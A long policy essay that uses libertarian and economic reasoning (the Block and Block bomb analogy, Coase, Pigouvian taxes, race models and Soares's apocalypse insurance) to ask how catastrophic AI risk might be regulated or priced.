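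AI also differs from the bomb because it can be used for defense, at least in computer security. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute (2026), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan point out that software has long found security flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone, including criminals, could download these tools, but they became mainly defensive because the people who run a system have better access to it than outsiders do. For a period during that change, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites. A model that breaks into networks can also check its user's own network for weaknesses, and the user can choose the target, so it passes Block and Block's test, as a bazooka does. A model that writes a self-spreading computer worm might fail the test, because nobody can be sure how far the worm will spread.

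Engineered pathogens are much more like the bomb. A person who releases a contagious virus cannot confine it to aggressors at any population density found on Earth. Vaccine researchers do need to understand such viruses, but under Block and Block's condition about the rocket, someone who claims a defensive purpose should have the means to carry it out. A vaccine laboratory has those means, while an anonymous customer who wants to make a virus spread faster probably does not.

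How much help a model gives also matters. Even with perfect instructions, an attacker cannot build a nuclear bomb without enriched uranium, which is hard to get. With pathogens, skill is more of the difficulty, and a model can supply it. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that an attacker still needs materials, specialised equipment and practical experience. They would rather tighten controls at those points, such as by screening orders for synthetic DNA. If they are right, the model is one component of a weapon, like Block and Block's distant trigger. The better its advice makes up for missing experience, the more the model resembles a trigger kept near the bomb.

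A system that escaped human control would resemble the missile that lands at random, because nobody would be aiming it. Distance would be no protection either. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky leaves products that endanger only willing customers to the buyer and seller, and products that also endanger bystanders, such as cigarettes, to cities and countries. He wants treaties for products that kill people on the other side of the planet, among which he includes superintelligent AI. On Block and Block's argument, no desert on Earth would be empty enough for such a system. The rule about who was there first gives the same result, because everyone alive would be within range and no developer could claim to have settled before them. This holds only if the system could kill people everywhere, which is the point in dispute.

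Publishing an AI model's weights is irreversible even if nobody has yet misused them, whereas officials can still dismantle a nuclear bomb that has not gone off. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that banning dangerous models would be much less effective than nuclear weapons controls have been. Enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck, but the techniques for building AI are widely known, and freely available models are at most a few months behind the best. To enforce such a ban, governments would have to license models, restrict both open weights and online access to capable models, and keep extending these controls as the technology advanced.

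The specialised chips that Yudkowsky's treaty would control are also a physical bottleneck. Controlling them could prevent someone from training a new frontier model, but it would do much less about a finished model that has leaked and can run on ordinary machines. A libertarian who would confiscate Bobby's bomb has a reason to intervene before the weights of an equally dangerous model are public, because a ban after that would mostly burden people who obey it.

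The danger of a bomb also depends on its design, which an inspector can examine. An AI model may be harmless to the public with its safeguards on but able to defeat a hardened network with them off, as in the British tests. Officials therefore cannot classify a model once, as they could a bomb, and would have to consider what it can do, which safeguards surround it and how easily a user could remove them.

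### Aircraft and virus laboratories

AI companies could claim the exemption that Block and Block give to aircraft and virus laboratories, since a general-purpose model is not a weapon. But Block's own reasoning weakens this exemption. Block argued in 2023 that a man may not swing his arms if there is "even a danger" of hitting somebody's nose. That principle covers danger regardless of the purpose of its source, so it would apply to a laboratory as much as to a bomb. To exempt the laboratory, Block needs to explain why its danger is acceptable, and the fact that it was not built as a weapon does not reduce the danger to people whom an escaped virus might kill.

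Permitting aircraft is easier to justify. A crash kills a limited number of people, the airline's insurers can usually compensate the families, and most people on the ground are free to fly themselves. A leak of a contagious virus has no such limit. A better reason for permitting the laboratory is that it can confine the virus, and Block and Block require the same of weapons. Permission then depends on whether the seals and filters work. A laboratory that handled the same virus on an open bench could not justify this by saying that it was doing research. The neighbours might also ask for inspections, citing the right to reassurance that Mack finds in Nozick.

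### Which AI systems the comparison reaches

Bobby's bomb is a close match for a model that gives strangers expert help with mass-casualty weapons and has no safeguards against it. A version with safeguards would serve nearly all of the model's many innocent uses, such as writing poems and correcting spelling, just as the empty casing serves the art lover. The ban would therefore take away mostly the dangerous help, and researchers with a real need could get access under supervision. Before imposing it, the state would have to establish that the help brings an attack substantially closer and that the safeguards hold. If users can strip out the safeguards within an hour of a release, both versions are equally dangerous, and the ban would have to cover publication of the weights as well. The case for a ban is weaker for a model whose only dangerous skill is breaking into computers, because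 defenders need the same skill.

The comparison with weapons of mass destruction does not apply to a general assistant that a company runs on its own computers with working safeguards. Such an assistant has many innocent uses, its answers mostly affect the person who asked, and the company can withdraw it. If its remote contribution to some crime justified a ban, chemistry textbooks should be banned too. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed a ban on distributing bomb-making instructions online. As Kapoor and Narayanan recount, the law that Congress eventually passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. An assistant that answers follow-up questions and corrects a user's mistakes is more like a hired expert than a textbook. This is a reason for the company to refuse some requests, but not for the state to ban the assistant.

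A training run is more like the virus laboratory. The company intends no harm, but it is working with something that might become dangerous before anyone has measured it. The comparison supports requiring secure computers, tests during training and perhaps inspections. It also supports stopping a run if the developer cannot show that it could contain the result. It does not support banning all training, just as the danger of smallpox does not justify closing every biology department. Yudkowsky would answer that no laboratory can contain a superintelligence. If that is true, a run likely to produce one should be treated like the bomb, even if the company hopes to use the result to cure diseases.

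Where the comparison with the bomb holds, it restricts governments as well as companies. If a government seized an unsafeguarded pathogen-design model from a company and passed it to its own weapons programme, it would be claiming a right that, on Rothbard's argument, nobody has.

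## Whether AI risk is a negative externality or a public-goods problem

The comparison with weapons covers only the most dangerous AI systems, and it depends on treating them as a threat to somebody's rights. Many classical liberals also accept a case for intervention that doesn't depend on anyone's aggression. In Milton Friedman's example of the polluted stream, the factory owner doesn't intend to harm the people downstream but can ignore the harm to them. AI danger might likewise be a negative externality, a harm that developers impose on outsiders. Or protection from catastrophe might be a public good, which everyone wants but nobody has enough reason to pay for. Both descriptions can fit the same danger, but they lead to different answers about who should pay to reduce it.

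### A project that is profitable only for its owner

Suppose a company expects to earn $20 billion from a new model that has a one-in-1,000 chance of helping somebody start an epidemic that kills 10 million people. US agencies value a life at $10 million, so those deaths would cost $100 trillion, and the expected cost to outsiders is $100 billion. Including that cost, the project has an expected loss of $80 billion. The company goes ahead anyway because other people bear the $100 billion cost.

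Fear of bankruptcy barely changes this. If the company is worth $500 billion and the epidemic would wipe it out, the expected loss to its shareholders is only $0.5 billion. A safeguard that costs $5 billion and halves the danger would save outsiders an expected $50 billion but shareholders only $0.25 billion, so the company has no financial reason to buy it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this a typical market failure and adds that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. The harm from an epidemic that began with a chatbot's advice could be all three.

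AI companies sometimes hold products back, but that doesn't show that they do so enough. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models a firm that risks security breaches when it uses capable AI. Because the firm bears part of the loss from a breach, it may use less AI than it would if breaches never happened. It may still use more than is best for society, because outsiders bear the rest.

### Coase's bargain

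The usual remedies for an externality are a tax, liability or a ban. Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, argued that the people involved could sometimes solve the problem themselves. His example is a rancher whose cattle stray onto a neighbour's land and eat the crops. A third steer would destroy another $3 of crops a year. If the rancher is liable, keeping the steer costs him $3 in compensation. If he isn't liable, the farmer would pay him up to $3 not to keep it, so keeping it means giving up that $3. Either way, he keeps the steer only if it is worth more than $3 to him after his other costs. As long as rights are clear and bargaining is free, the liability rule affects who pays whom but not the size of the herd.

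By the same reasoning, the $20 billion project would not go ahead. If the company needed the public's permission, it would have to offer $100 billion, so it would give up. If it were free to proceed, the public could pay it to stop. Eight billion people would need to give $2.50 each to replace its profit, and the danger costs them $12.50 each on average, so everyone could gain from a deal in which each person paid $3.

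Nobody could arrange such a deal. According to Coase, a bargain requires finding the other parties, telling them the terms, negotiating, drawing up a contract and checking that people keep to it. Doing this for eight billion people would cost far more than $2.50 a head. Each of them would also do best by letting the others pay. If the law instead required everyone's consent, a single person could hold out for most of the gain. And once the public had paid one company to stop, others could announce dangerous projects in the hope of being paid too. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, adds in the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026) that future generations have the most to lose from extinction and cannot bargain, buy insurance or sue.

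When bargaining fails, the outcome depends heavily on the initial legal rule. If the law lets the company proceed, it will, even though the public would have paid it to stop. Coase thought regulation was especially likely to help where a nuisance affects many people, and an AI catastrophe would affect more people than any factory's smoke. But he did not think failed bargaining was enough to justify regulation. Regulations come from a "fallible administration subject to political pressures", and he thought doing nothing would often be the cheapest choice. His argument requires comparing real markets with real governments, and free-market critics of AI regulation expect governments to do worse.

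Followers of Nozick would object instead to Coase's view of harm as reciprocal. Coase reasons that protecting a farmer's crops from a rancher's cattle hurts the rancher, so he asks which of them the law should allow to harm the other. That is reasonable for cattle and crops, but much less so when a bystander objects to a risk of death, because a person who refuses to be killed is not harming anyone. A rights theorist would therefore start by giving the public a right to safety, whatever the bargaining costs, but would still face Nozick's problem of how small a risk that right covers.

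### When restraint helps only the competition

Free-market economists who fear AI have described how externalities become harder to solve in stages. A noisy bakery can settle with its neighbours by giving them free bread. If its smoke covers a city, there are too many victims for such a deal, but a city government can handle it. Smoke that covers the planet requires an agreement between governments. If the damage also comes decades later, politicians who face an election soon have little reason to act, and they have even less if experts disagree about whether the smoke is harmful. AI risk is global and disputed, and the benefits of AI arrive long before the feared catastrophe.

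Competition stops even a worried company from acting alone. If it delays a model for another six months of tests, customers go to a less careful rival and the world is hardly safer. An engineer who resigns in protest reduces the danger only by the difference between her own skill and her replacement's. Everyone in the industry might therefore expect disaster, be willing to take a large pay cut to avoid it, and still carry on. The argument is weaker for the head of a leading company, who can move billions of dollars into safety research, because nobody automatically replaces that money.

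Competition law generally forbids rival companies to agree to restrict output. An exemption would let AI developers agree to slow down, and it should interest libertarians because it removes a restriction instead of adding one. Such an agreement might benefit the public, even though Smith warned that when people of the same trade meet, the conversation ends in "a conspiracy against the public". But each member would gain by cheating, new firms could ignore the agreement, and a successful cartel would have high profits and control of a very powerful technology.

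### Developers would die too

An AI developer would not survive human extinction, whereas a factory owner can live upwind of the smoke. Developers therefore bear part of the harm they risk causing, and one might expect self-preservation to restrain them as regulation would.

The owners of an AI company receive its profits but bear only a tiny share of the monetary cost of extinction risk. Suppose that 1,000 people own and run a company, and that each values his or her own life at $100 million, ten times the official figure. A 1% chance of extinction costs them $1 billion altogether, and it costs everyone else $800 trillion at the official figure. The risk to their own lives would lead the owners to turn down a project that earned them half a billion dollars, but they would accept one that earned them $20 billion.

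A race can remove even this restraint. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two rivals, each of which can be first to deploy a system that outperforms people at everything. The system is safe with probability π, and then the prize V goes to the leader except for a share S that goes to the follower. Otherwise both suffer a loss D. Deployment costs the leader I. Their expected payoffs are:

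leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

Each rival expects to lose the same amount from a catastrophe whether it leads or follows, so that loss doesn't affect its choice between the two. Suppose the leader spends $100 billion on deployment, and there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe that costs each side $10 trillion. If there is no catastrophe, the leader gets a $1 trillion prize and the follower gets nothing. The leader can then expect to lose $200 billion and the follower $1 trillion. Both would rather lead, though both would be better off if neither deployed. If the catastrophe were ten times as bad, the leader would expect to lose $9.2 trillion and the follower $10 trillion, so leading would still be better by $800 billion.

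A developer that thinks its own system is safer has even more reason to hurry. If it believes its system is 95% safe and the rival's 90%, getting there first cuts the chance of losing $10 trillion by five percentage points, which is worth another $500 billion. In this version, a worse catastrophe speeds up the race, which is an uncomfortable result for companies that say they must lead the field to keep it safe.

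Tan assumes, however, that if one side waits, the other will deploy anyway, so waiting never improves safety. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, study an earlier decision, in which two countries choose at the same time whether to speed up development by neglecting precautions. They find that when the perceived costs of speeding up exceed the advantage of being first, the countries may still race, but cooperation becomes more stable. Fear of death can thus restrain developers who believe their rivals will hold back too, but it has little effect on those who are sure their rivals won't.

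### Benefits to outsiders

AI also benefits people who neither buy nor sell it. If a company's model leads to a cheap malaria vaccine, the vaccine will save children who have never heard of the company. Suppose the project in the first example gives outsiders $150 billion in benefits. Together with the company's $20 billion profit, these outweigh the $100 billion of expected harm, so a ban would make the world $70 billion worse off. A charge for the harm alone would have the same effect, because the company would drop the project rather than pay $100 billion to earn $20 billion.

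But the benefits do not justify leaving out the safeguard. It still costs $5 billion and saves outsiders $50 billion, and the company still has no reason to buy it. Spillover benefits can justify going ahead with a project, but they justify skipping a precaution only if the precaution would destroy those benefits. A long delay might do that, since people would die of diseases that the model could have helped to cure. In earlier work on AI and growth, Jones found that fairly large risks of extinction can be worth taking if AI greatly reduces deaths from other causes. Faster income growth is a weaker reason to accept such risks, since extra money is worth less to people as they get richer.

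Nozick's side constraints forbid weighing the lives that a vaccine saves against the deaths of bystanders in an epidemic. Such weighing is easier to justify when everyone shares both the risk and the benefit, because each person might then accept the risk for his or her own sake.

### Losing a job and losing a life

Some people fear that AI will push humans aside gradually and without violence, by doing every job better and more cheaply. A translator who loses her customers to an AI system is harmed by a transaction between other people. Economists call this a pecuniary externality, meaning a loss that reaches someone only through prices. They usually do not count it as a market failure because, unlike a death in an epidemic, the loss is offset by someone else's gain. If the price of translating a report falls from $500 to $5, the translator loses at most $495 and her old customer saves that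 much.

Libertarians have a further reason to separate a translator's lost income from the harm a pathogen does. The translator owns her skill and her computer, but she never owned her customers or the price they used to pay. If she had a right to that price, every new bakery that drove down an old one's prices would violate the old one's rights. Mill likewise held that people who lose in a competitive examination have no right to be protected from that loss. A pathogen, by contrast, damages its victim's body, which she does own.

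The distinction becomes harder to accept if AI displaces nearly everyone. People who own no land or shares live by selling their labour, and if nobody wants to buy it, they could starve even though every transaction is voluntary. Nozick thought that property rights have a limit when someone's holdings leave others worse off than they would be without private property. His example was a man who owns the only water hole in a desert and may not charge what he likes. If the owners of AI systems came to control nearly everything that people need to live, a follower of Nozick could use this limit to justify some claim on what they own, but not a ban on building the systems. If AI systems or their owners took people's land by force, or seized the government, that would be ordinary aggression.

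### Real externalities and pretexts

Almost anything a person does affects somebody, so an official who wants to control an activity can nearly always find an externality. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, counts public fear among the costs of catastrophic risk, even if no catastrophe happens. *Cognitive Debt* (2026) treats people's ability to check what AI systems tell them as a public good, so that someone who lets a model do his thinking harms society by becoming less skilled. Rothbard mocked this kind of reasoning with his joke about compulsory vitamins, since it would also let the state tax people for watching television instead of reading.

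A libertarian can reasonably ask how the activity would damage other people's bodies or property. Helping someone create a pathogen can do such damage, but weakening a stranger's arithmetic does not. Fear is a harder case because Nozick gave it some weight, though he admitted that the argument was weak. If fear alone counted, campaigners could increase what a company owes by frightening people. The company could also increase it by boasting about how powerful its models are, and *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* notes that developers have an incentive to do this.

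The harm also has to be large enough to be worth dealing with. *Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI* argues that libertarians may want whoever causes a big externality to pay for it, but accepts that many externalities, such as the smell of a neighbour's cooking, are not worth charging for because of the bureaucracy and its chilling effect on everyone else.

A rule's design is often the best evidence that its stated purpose is a pretext. A rule meant to prevent epidemics would bind every developer whose models could help start one, including government laboratories and the companies that lobbied for the rule. It would be relaxed if tests showed that the models gave no real help. If the rule's supporters cannot name any result that would lead them to drop it, they probably want it for some other reason.

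Catastrophic AI risk does well on most of these tests. The claimed harm is death, the victims have not consented and cannot move away, and the amounts at stake are far larger than any billing costs. But the evidence is weak. Forecasts of the probability differ more than a hundredfold, and an official who chose the highest could justify almost any rule. This is a good reason to base rules on how particular systems behave in tests, which outsiders can repeat, rather than on estimates of the probability of catastrophe.

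### Safety as a public good

If scientists find a reliable way to keep AI systems under human control, or build a network that detects a new virus within days, everyone is safer, including those who paid nothing. National defence, the first duty Smith gave the state, protects people in the same way.

Not everything that companies call AI safety is a public good. A model that follows instructions and doesn't delete its user's files is a better product, and customers will pay for it. In an Australian Treasury lecture, Leigh says that spending on capability brings mainly private gains and spending on safety mainly social ones. That is too simple for safety work that improves the product, but much closer to the truth for research into dangers that no customer notices and for defences against other people's models.

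Public goods attract free-riders. A protective programme might cost $80 billion and be worth $100 to each of the world's eight billion people, or $800 billion in all. Each person's equal share of the cost would be $10. But one person's $10 makes no noticeable difference, and he will enjoy the protection anyway if others pay. If everyone reasons like this, the programme goes unfunded even though it is worth ten times its cost.

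Similar reasoning applies to countries. A country with 4% of the world's people would gain $32 billion from the programme, so it would not pay $80 billion alone. A country with 20% would gain $160 billion, so it would pay. But it would stop spending once further protection cost more than it was worth to its own citizens, however much foreigners still stood to gain.

The main obstacle to research is money, because one country can pay for a discovery and give it to the rest. Restraint is harder to secure this way, because a system that escapes from a foreign laboratory can kill a country's citizens however much that country spends on supervising its own laboratories. An army can defend its own territory even if other countries neglect theirs, but protection from an uncontrolled AI system may be only as good as the precautions of the least careful country that can build one.

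There may also be a psychological obstacle. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, argue that extinction risk makes people less willing to invest in the future. People who care about their descendants can partly offset their own mortality by having children, but they can't offset extinction this way. If the chance of extinction is 1% a year, a benefit 50 years away is worth about 61% as much as the same benefit today, even with no other reason for impatience. At 5% a year, it is worth about 8% as much. Growiec and Prettner conclude that a greater threat weakens the incentive to prevent it. However, their formula takes the risk as given. Spending that lowers the risk also makes the future more likely to arrive, which is a reason to spend more when the danger is greater.

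### Paying for safety without a state

Private donors can supply some public goods, and foundations already pay for AI safety research. A group can also use an assurance contract, in which each person promises money on condition that the total reaches a target and gets it back if it doesn't. Contributors then don't have to fear wasting money on a failed project, but a person who expects the target to be met anyway can still stay out. The economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed the dominant assurance contract, in which the organiser also pays a bonus to everyone who pledged if the target is missed. Pledging then leaves each person better off whether the project succeeds or fails, provided that each pledge is needed. That condition could hold for ten governments or large companies, but never for eight billion people.

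Rivals sometimes share safety knowledge. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points out that Boeing and Airbus cooperate on aviation safety although they compete for sales, and argues that some AI safety findings likewise give a competitor very little advantage. This reasoning applies better to a method of testing models than to a decision not to build something profitable.

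The natural private way to arrange restraint is a conditional pledge, in which each company promises to stop if the others do. Whether it can succeed depends on which game the companies are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by racing whatever the others do, so a pledge fails unless somebody enforces it. In a stag hunt, each prefers restraint if the others are restrained and races only out of fear that they won't be. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* uses this distinction to separate building nuclear weapons, which can resemble a prisoner's dilemma, from using them against a country that can strike back, which resembles a stag hunt. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the race between states to build superintelligence is a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage,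 a race for it risks war and loss of control, so a state that cares most about survival should prefer that nobody races.

If they are right, the rivals mainly need a way to check on one another. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), however, holds that a company cannot credibly promise to maintain its safety standards without outside enforcement. Tan also expects voluntary pauses to fail, because they leave the prize for winning as large as before, and suggests that rivals share it. In the example above, if the follower received half of the $1 trillion, the leader would receive no more than the follower but would bear the $100 billion cost. A minimal state could enforce such an agreement between companies as an ordinary contract, if competition law allowed it. No court can enforce one between countries, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews proposals to attract governments by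 other means, such as a joint research laboratory.

If private arrangements fall short, a libertarian must decide whether the state may tax people for their own protection. Nozick denied that receiving a benefit creates a duty to pay for it. In his example, a man who has enjoyed the entertainment his neighbours broadcast over a public-address system does not owe them a day's work. But defenders of a minimal state let it collect money for police and armies. Protection against an engineered virus is protection against violence, so it fits the minimal state's role more easily than a shield against asteroids would. Anarcho-capitalists reject taxation for either purpose.

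### How much protection is worth buying

The most careful estimate of the benefit comes from Jones's model, which gave 15.8% of income as the best amount to spend. It treats society as a single person who divides each year's income between consumption and safety for a decade. The model starts with a 1% risk, half of which can be removed by spending, with diminishing returns. Spending a full year's output would remove half of that removable part. At the best level of spending, the total risk falls to 0.67%.

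Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Change to Jones's baseline | Best share of income to spend each year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's output removes a fifth of the removable risk, not half | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million instead of $10 million | 8.3% |
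| One future generation counts too | 29.5% |

Jones then ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random, including risks from zero to 2%. The best share averaged 8.1%, or nearly $7,000 a year for each American. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in another 33%, where the risk was mostly very small or spending did little to reduce it.

Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, accepts Jones's main conclusion that society should invest heavily against the threat, but notes that Jones doesn't say who would do it. Chevalier also tried a different way of valuing lives. According to Gans, in *I think we will be ok*, what societies spend on protection from asteroids implies a value of only about $750,000 per life. Jones's formula gives zero spending in the baseline case for any value below roughly $2.4 million, so using this figure would reverse the result. However, asteroid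 defence is itself a public good, so spending on it may be low because countries rely on one another to pay, not because people value their lives so little.

The weakest assumption is probably the one about how much a trillion dollars of safety research would reduce the danger, since nobody has measured this. Gans thinks that the only known method is to slow AI progress drastically, and that this isn't happening because AI is too valuable. If so, much of the "spending" would be products that people never get. But Gans means the value that buyers and investors see in AI, and the externality arose because market prices leave out the danger to everyone else.

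The model contains only one person, so it has no free-riders and no victims. It estimates what humanity would pay if it could act as one person. A classical liberal can accept that estimate and still deny that a government would spend the money well. Jones notes that AI laboratories' decisions have huge effects on outsiders, and asks whether governments should tax AI chips and spend the revenue on safety research. The tax would treat AI risk as an externality, while the research spending would treat it as a public-goods problem.

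### Who should pay

If the danger is an externality, the remedy is to make developers pay for the risk they create, through a charge in advance or liability afterwards. They would then have a reason to buy the $5 billion safeguard, and officials would not have to know which safeguard was best. This remedy suits dangers from an identifiable company, and it fits the libertarian view that people should answer for the harm they do to others. But it does nothing about developers in countries that impose no such charge.

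If protection is a public good, somebody has to fund it or make a common rule. Research that anyone can use and early warning of epidemics need money from donors or taxes. Restraint needs a rule that binds all competitors at once, and if they are in different countries, that means a treaty.

Treating all protection against AI risk as a public good would benefit developers, since taxpayers would then pay for tests and safeguards that only the companies' own products make necessary. This would be like making people downstream buy a factory's filters. A classical liberal has reason to charge the companies for these measures and to spend public money only on protection against dangers for which no one can be made to pay, such as a virus made by an unknown attacker or a model whose developer no longer exists.

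## Charging developers in advance: taxes and payments for risk

In 1920 the economist Arthur Pigou argued that governments should tax activities whose costs fall partly on outsiders. A factory's tax would equal the damage its smoke does. For a catastrophe that may never happen, a Pigouvian tax would have to equal the expected damage:

charge = probability of the catastrophe × loss if it happens

Suppose a model has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a disaster that would cost outsiders $50 trillion. A charge equal to the expected harm would be $5 billion. If better security halves the chance, the charge falls to $2.5 billion, so the company gains if the security costs less than $2.5 billion. It will keep adding precautions until the next one would cost more than it saves in charges. But to set the charge, officials have to know how dangerous the model is with those precautions in place.

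The danger from an AI model is much harder to measure than smoke. A carbon tax can be charged per tonne because each tonne does about the same damage. A reader of *Data Taxation*, a proposal to slow AI progress with a tax, pointed out in a reply that AI has no such unit. The first company to train a model more powerful than any before it adds significant danger, and each later company that trains a similar or weaker one adds somewhat less. If officials charged each company only for the danger it adds, a company whose rivals are about to build the same system could say that it owes almost nothing. Officials would need some rule for dividing the total danger among the companies.

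According to the survey *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, a corrective tax should fall on something measurable that is close to the harm and within the company's power to reduce. If the harm is irreversible, the tax should apply early, to development rather than customers' later use. The survey accepts that the probability and size of an AI catastrophe are speculative, and it suggests windfall taxes on unusually high profits to address the dangers of very large models. But a company that halved its risk and earned the same profit would pay the same windfall tax. Such a tax could fund inspectors, but the classical-liberal case for making people pay for the harm they do doesn't support it, because it isn't a charge for harm. The survey also considers lower taxes for companies whose models pass public safety tests. That would reward safety unless companies learned to pass the tests without making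 their models safer.

### Apocalypse insurance

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of extinction from AI, has proposed a charge paid to the people in danger instead of the treasury. His post *Apocalypse insurance, and the hardline libertarian take on AI risk* (So8res, 2023) starts with a neighbour whose factory produces lead dust that threatens a child's health. A libertarian can let the factory run if the owner pays for the damage. But someone who risks more damage than he can pay for keeps any gains and leaves the losses to others. Soares calls this "theft with extra steps" and thinks AI companies are doing it to everyone alive.

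Ordinary liability insurance against extinction would cost a company very little, because nobody would be left to claim. Soares therefore wants the company to pay each person it endangers before it is allowed to take the risk. His proposal is close to Nozick's third rule. He compares the risk to that of planes crashing into the houses they fly over. In principle, airlines could owe the people below a tiny sum for that risk, which would give the airlines a reason to build safer planes. When the risk is small and the profit large, both sides can gain from the trade. Soares thinks the risk from AI is so large that the price would stop reckless companies.

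People receive the money whether or not disaster comes, so the scheme isn't insurance, despite its name. A follower of Rothbard wouldn't agree that it prevents theft either, because a developer whose system proves harmless has taken nothing. A closer comparison may be a clerk who bets a client's savings on a horse, wins, and puts the money back. The client has lost nothing, but most libertarians would still say that the clerk wronged him, because the savings were not the clerk's to bet.

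In theory the scheme needs no state. People could refuse to trade with anyone who endangered others without paying, just as they might refuse to trade with thieves. Soares doubts that the world can organise this. But states already exist, and alliances between them have had some success with nuclear weapons. He therefore calls for a worldwide shutdown of AI development, enforced by states, until researchers understand what they are building. He describes this as a last resort after years of technical research failed to solve the problem, and he does not expect it to work either. A shutdown restricts more than a charge does, because it also stops projects safe enough that their developers could afford the charge. If the danger is as large as Soares believes, no current project is that safe, and the two policies would have the same effect.

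### What the bill would be

Governments put a price on small risks of death with the *value of a statistical life*, which they derive from what people will pay to reduce such risks. The $10 million used so far is a round number. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives $14.2 million for 2025. At that value, a 0.1% risk of death costs each person $14,200, about a sixth of the $85,000 that Jones gives for yearly US output per head. The bill changes in proportion to the probability:

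| Risk of death | Payment per person | Total for 340 million Americans |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $1,420 | $480 billion |
| 0.1% | $14,200 | $4.8 trillion |
| 1% | $142,000 | $48 trillion |

Experts' estimates differ by more than the hundredfold range in this table. The totals leave out about 96% of the people in danger. Paying everyone in the world at the American rate for a 0.1% risk would cost $114 trillion, roughly the world's annual output. A regulator could use lower values for poorer countries, where people have less money to spend on safety, but a rights theorist would object that a poor person's right not to be killed is no weaker than a rich person's.

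A project that earned $20 billion could afford to pay Americans for the risk of killing them all only if the chance of that were below about 1 in 240,000. Nobody can measure a chance that small, so a charge for extinction risk would in effect ban any project that officials thought even slightly dangerous. The charge could work as a real price for smaller disasters. A 1% chance of 10,000 deaths would cost a developer $1.42 billion, which a large company could pay and would want to reduce.

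A reader who replied to Soares calculated a much lower figure. The reader used a 0.38% risk of an AI apocalypse before 2100, estimated by people with strong forecasting records, and valued the world at 20 times its yearly output. With output of about $105 trillion, the expected loss is roughly $8 trillion, or about $100 billion a year in 77 equal payments. The reader noted that this leaves out the value of human life. If we instead value all eight billion lives at the American figure, the same risk and schedule give $5.6 trillion a year. Instalments are also a poor fit for this risk, because if the world ended after ten payments, the company would have paid only about an eighth of what it owed.

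Lawyers faced the same problem when some people feared that a particle accelerator might destroy the Earth. The American judge Richard Posner valued each life at only $50,000, because he thought people ask for disproportionately little money to bear very small risks, and perhaps none for the smallest. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) rejects this, arguing that a life is worth the same however small the risk to it. It values each life at $5 million, so the loss of six billion people comes to $30 quadrillion, a hundred times the total under Posner's figure. Posner may be right about how people behave, but if regulators charged nothing for tiny risks, a company could avoid the charge by dividing a large risk into many tiny ones.

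### People who would refuse any price

Multiplying a risk by $14.2 million makes sense only if the risk is small. Someone who would accept $14,200 for a 0.1% risk of death would not necessarily accept $14.2 million for certain death. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) estimates that society should be willing to give up at least 70% of its yearly consumption to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. If the value of extra consumption falls faster as people get richer, society would either give up almost everything to avoid the risk or prefer not to build the AI at all. A payment is also worth less the sooner the disaster may come, because people have less time to spend it.

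One participant in the discussion of Soares's proposal would accept a 16% chance of death for $1 million but, if already worth $50 million, would refuse any sum. If the company needs everybody's consent, one such person can stop it. If officials set the price, nobody has a veto, but the arrangement becomes the kind of forced sale Nozick objected to. Soares defends the scheme as a trade that benefits both sides, but this defence applies only to the version with a veto. In practice, that version would forbid any project that endangered everyone, including the flights he uses as an example.

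### Paying with future wealth

No company has trillions of dollars, so Soares would let developers pay partly with a share of the wealth their systems may create. A critic replied with the example of a company that plans to keep 10% of the universe and give humanity the rest. If required to pay for the risk, the company could promise humanity 91% instead of 90%. The extra 1% is worth far more than $100 billion a year on paper, but promising it makes nobody safer. However, forbidding such promises could block a project with a 0.38% chance of destroying the world and a 99% chance of making it vastly better.

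Soares saw part of the difficulty. He doubted that companies had the right to give away the future, and thought a company should perhaps borrow only against gains that would not happen without that company. If a safer rival would deliver the same cures two years later, the company could offer only the value of having them two years sooner.

A promised share could still encourage safety if it grew with the danger and a court could enforce it. But a company that controlled a superintelligent system might be too powerful for any court to hold it to its promise. Stock handed over today would be better, because people could sell it at once. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* describes a bill by the US senator Bernie Sanders that would tax large AI companies once, in stock, to start a public investment fund. The bill is not a charge for catastrophic risk. A drawback of charging for that risk in stock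 is that the people the charge was meant to protect would gain financially if the company went ahead.

### Who sets the charge, and when

An official who raised the estimated risk from 0.1% to 1% would add more than $43 trillion to the American bill. The official could close a company by raising its bill, without proving that it had done anything wrong. Later events would not show whether the estimate had been right, since a catastrophe with a 1% chance usually does not happen. Companies would also have a strong reason to lobby for a low estimate. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* warns that well-funded AI firms could win exemptions and narrow definitions, while the people the tax is meant to help are too scattered to resist. Firms might also move to countries that charge less.

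Soares suggests using large real-money prediction markets, in which people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. The price of a contract serves as an estimate of the event's probability. This would take the decision away from a single official and reward people for being right. But no one would be alive to collect on a contract on human extinction, so its price would be close to zero however great the danger.

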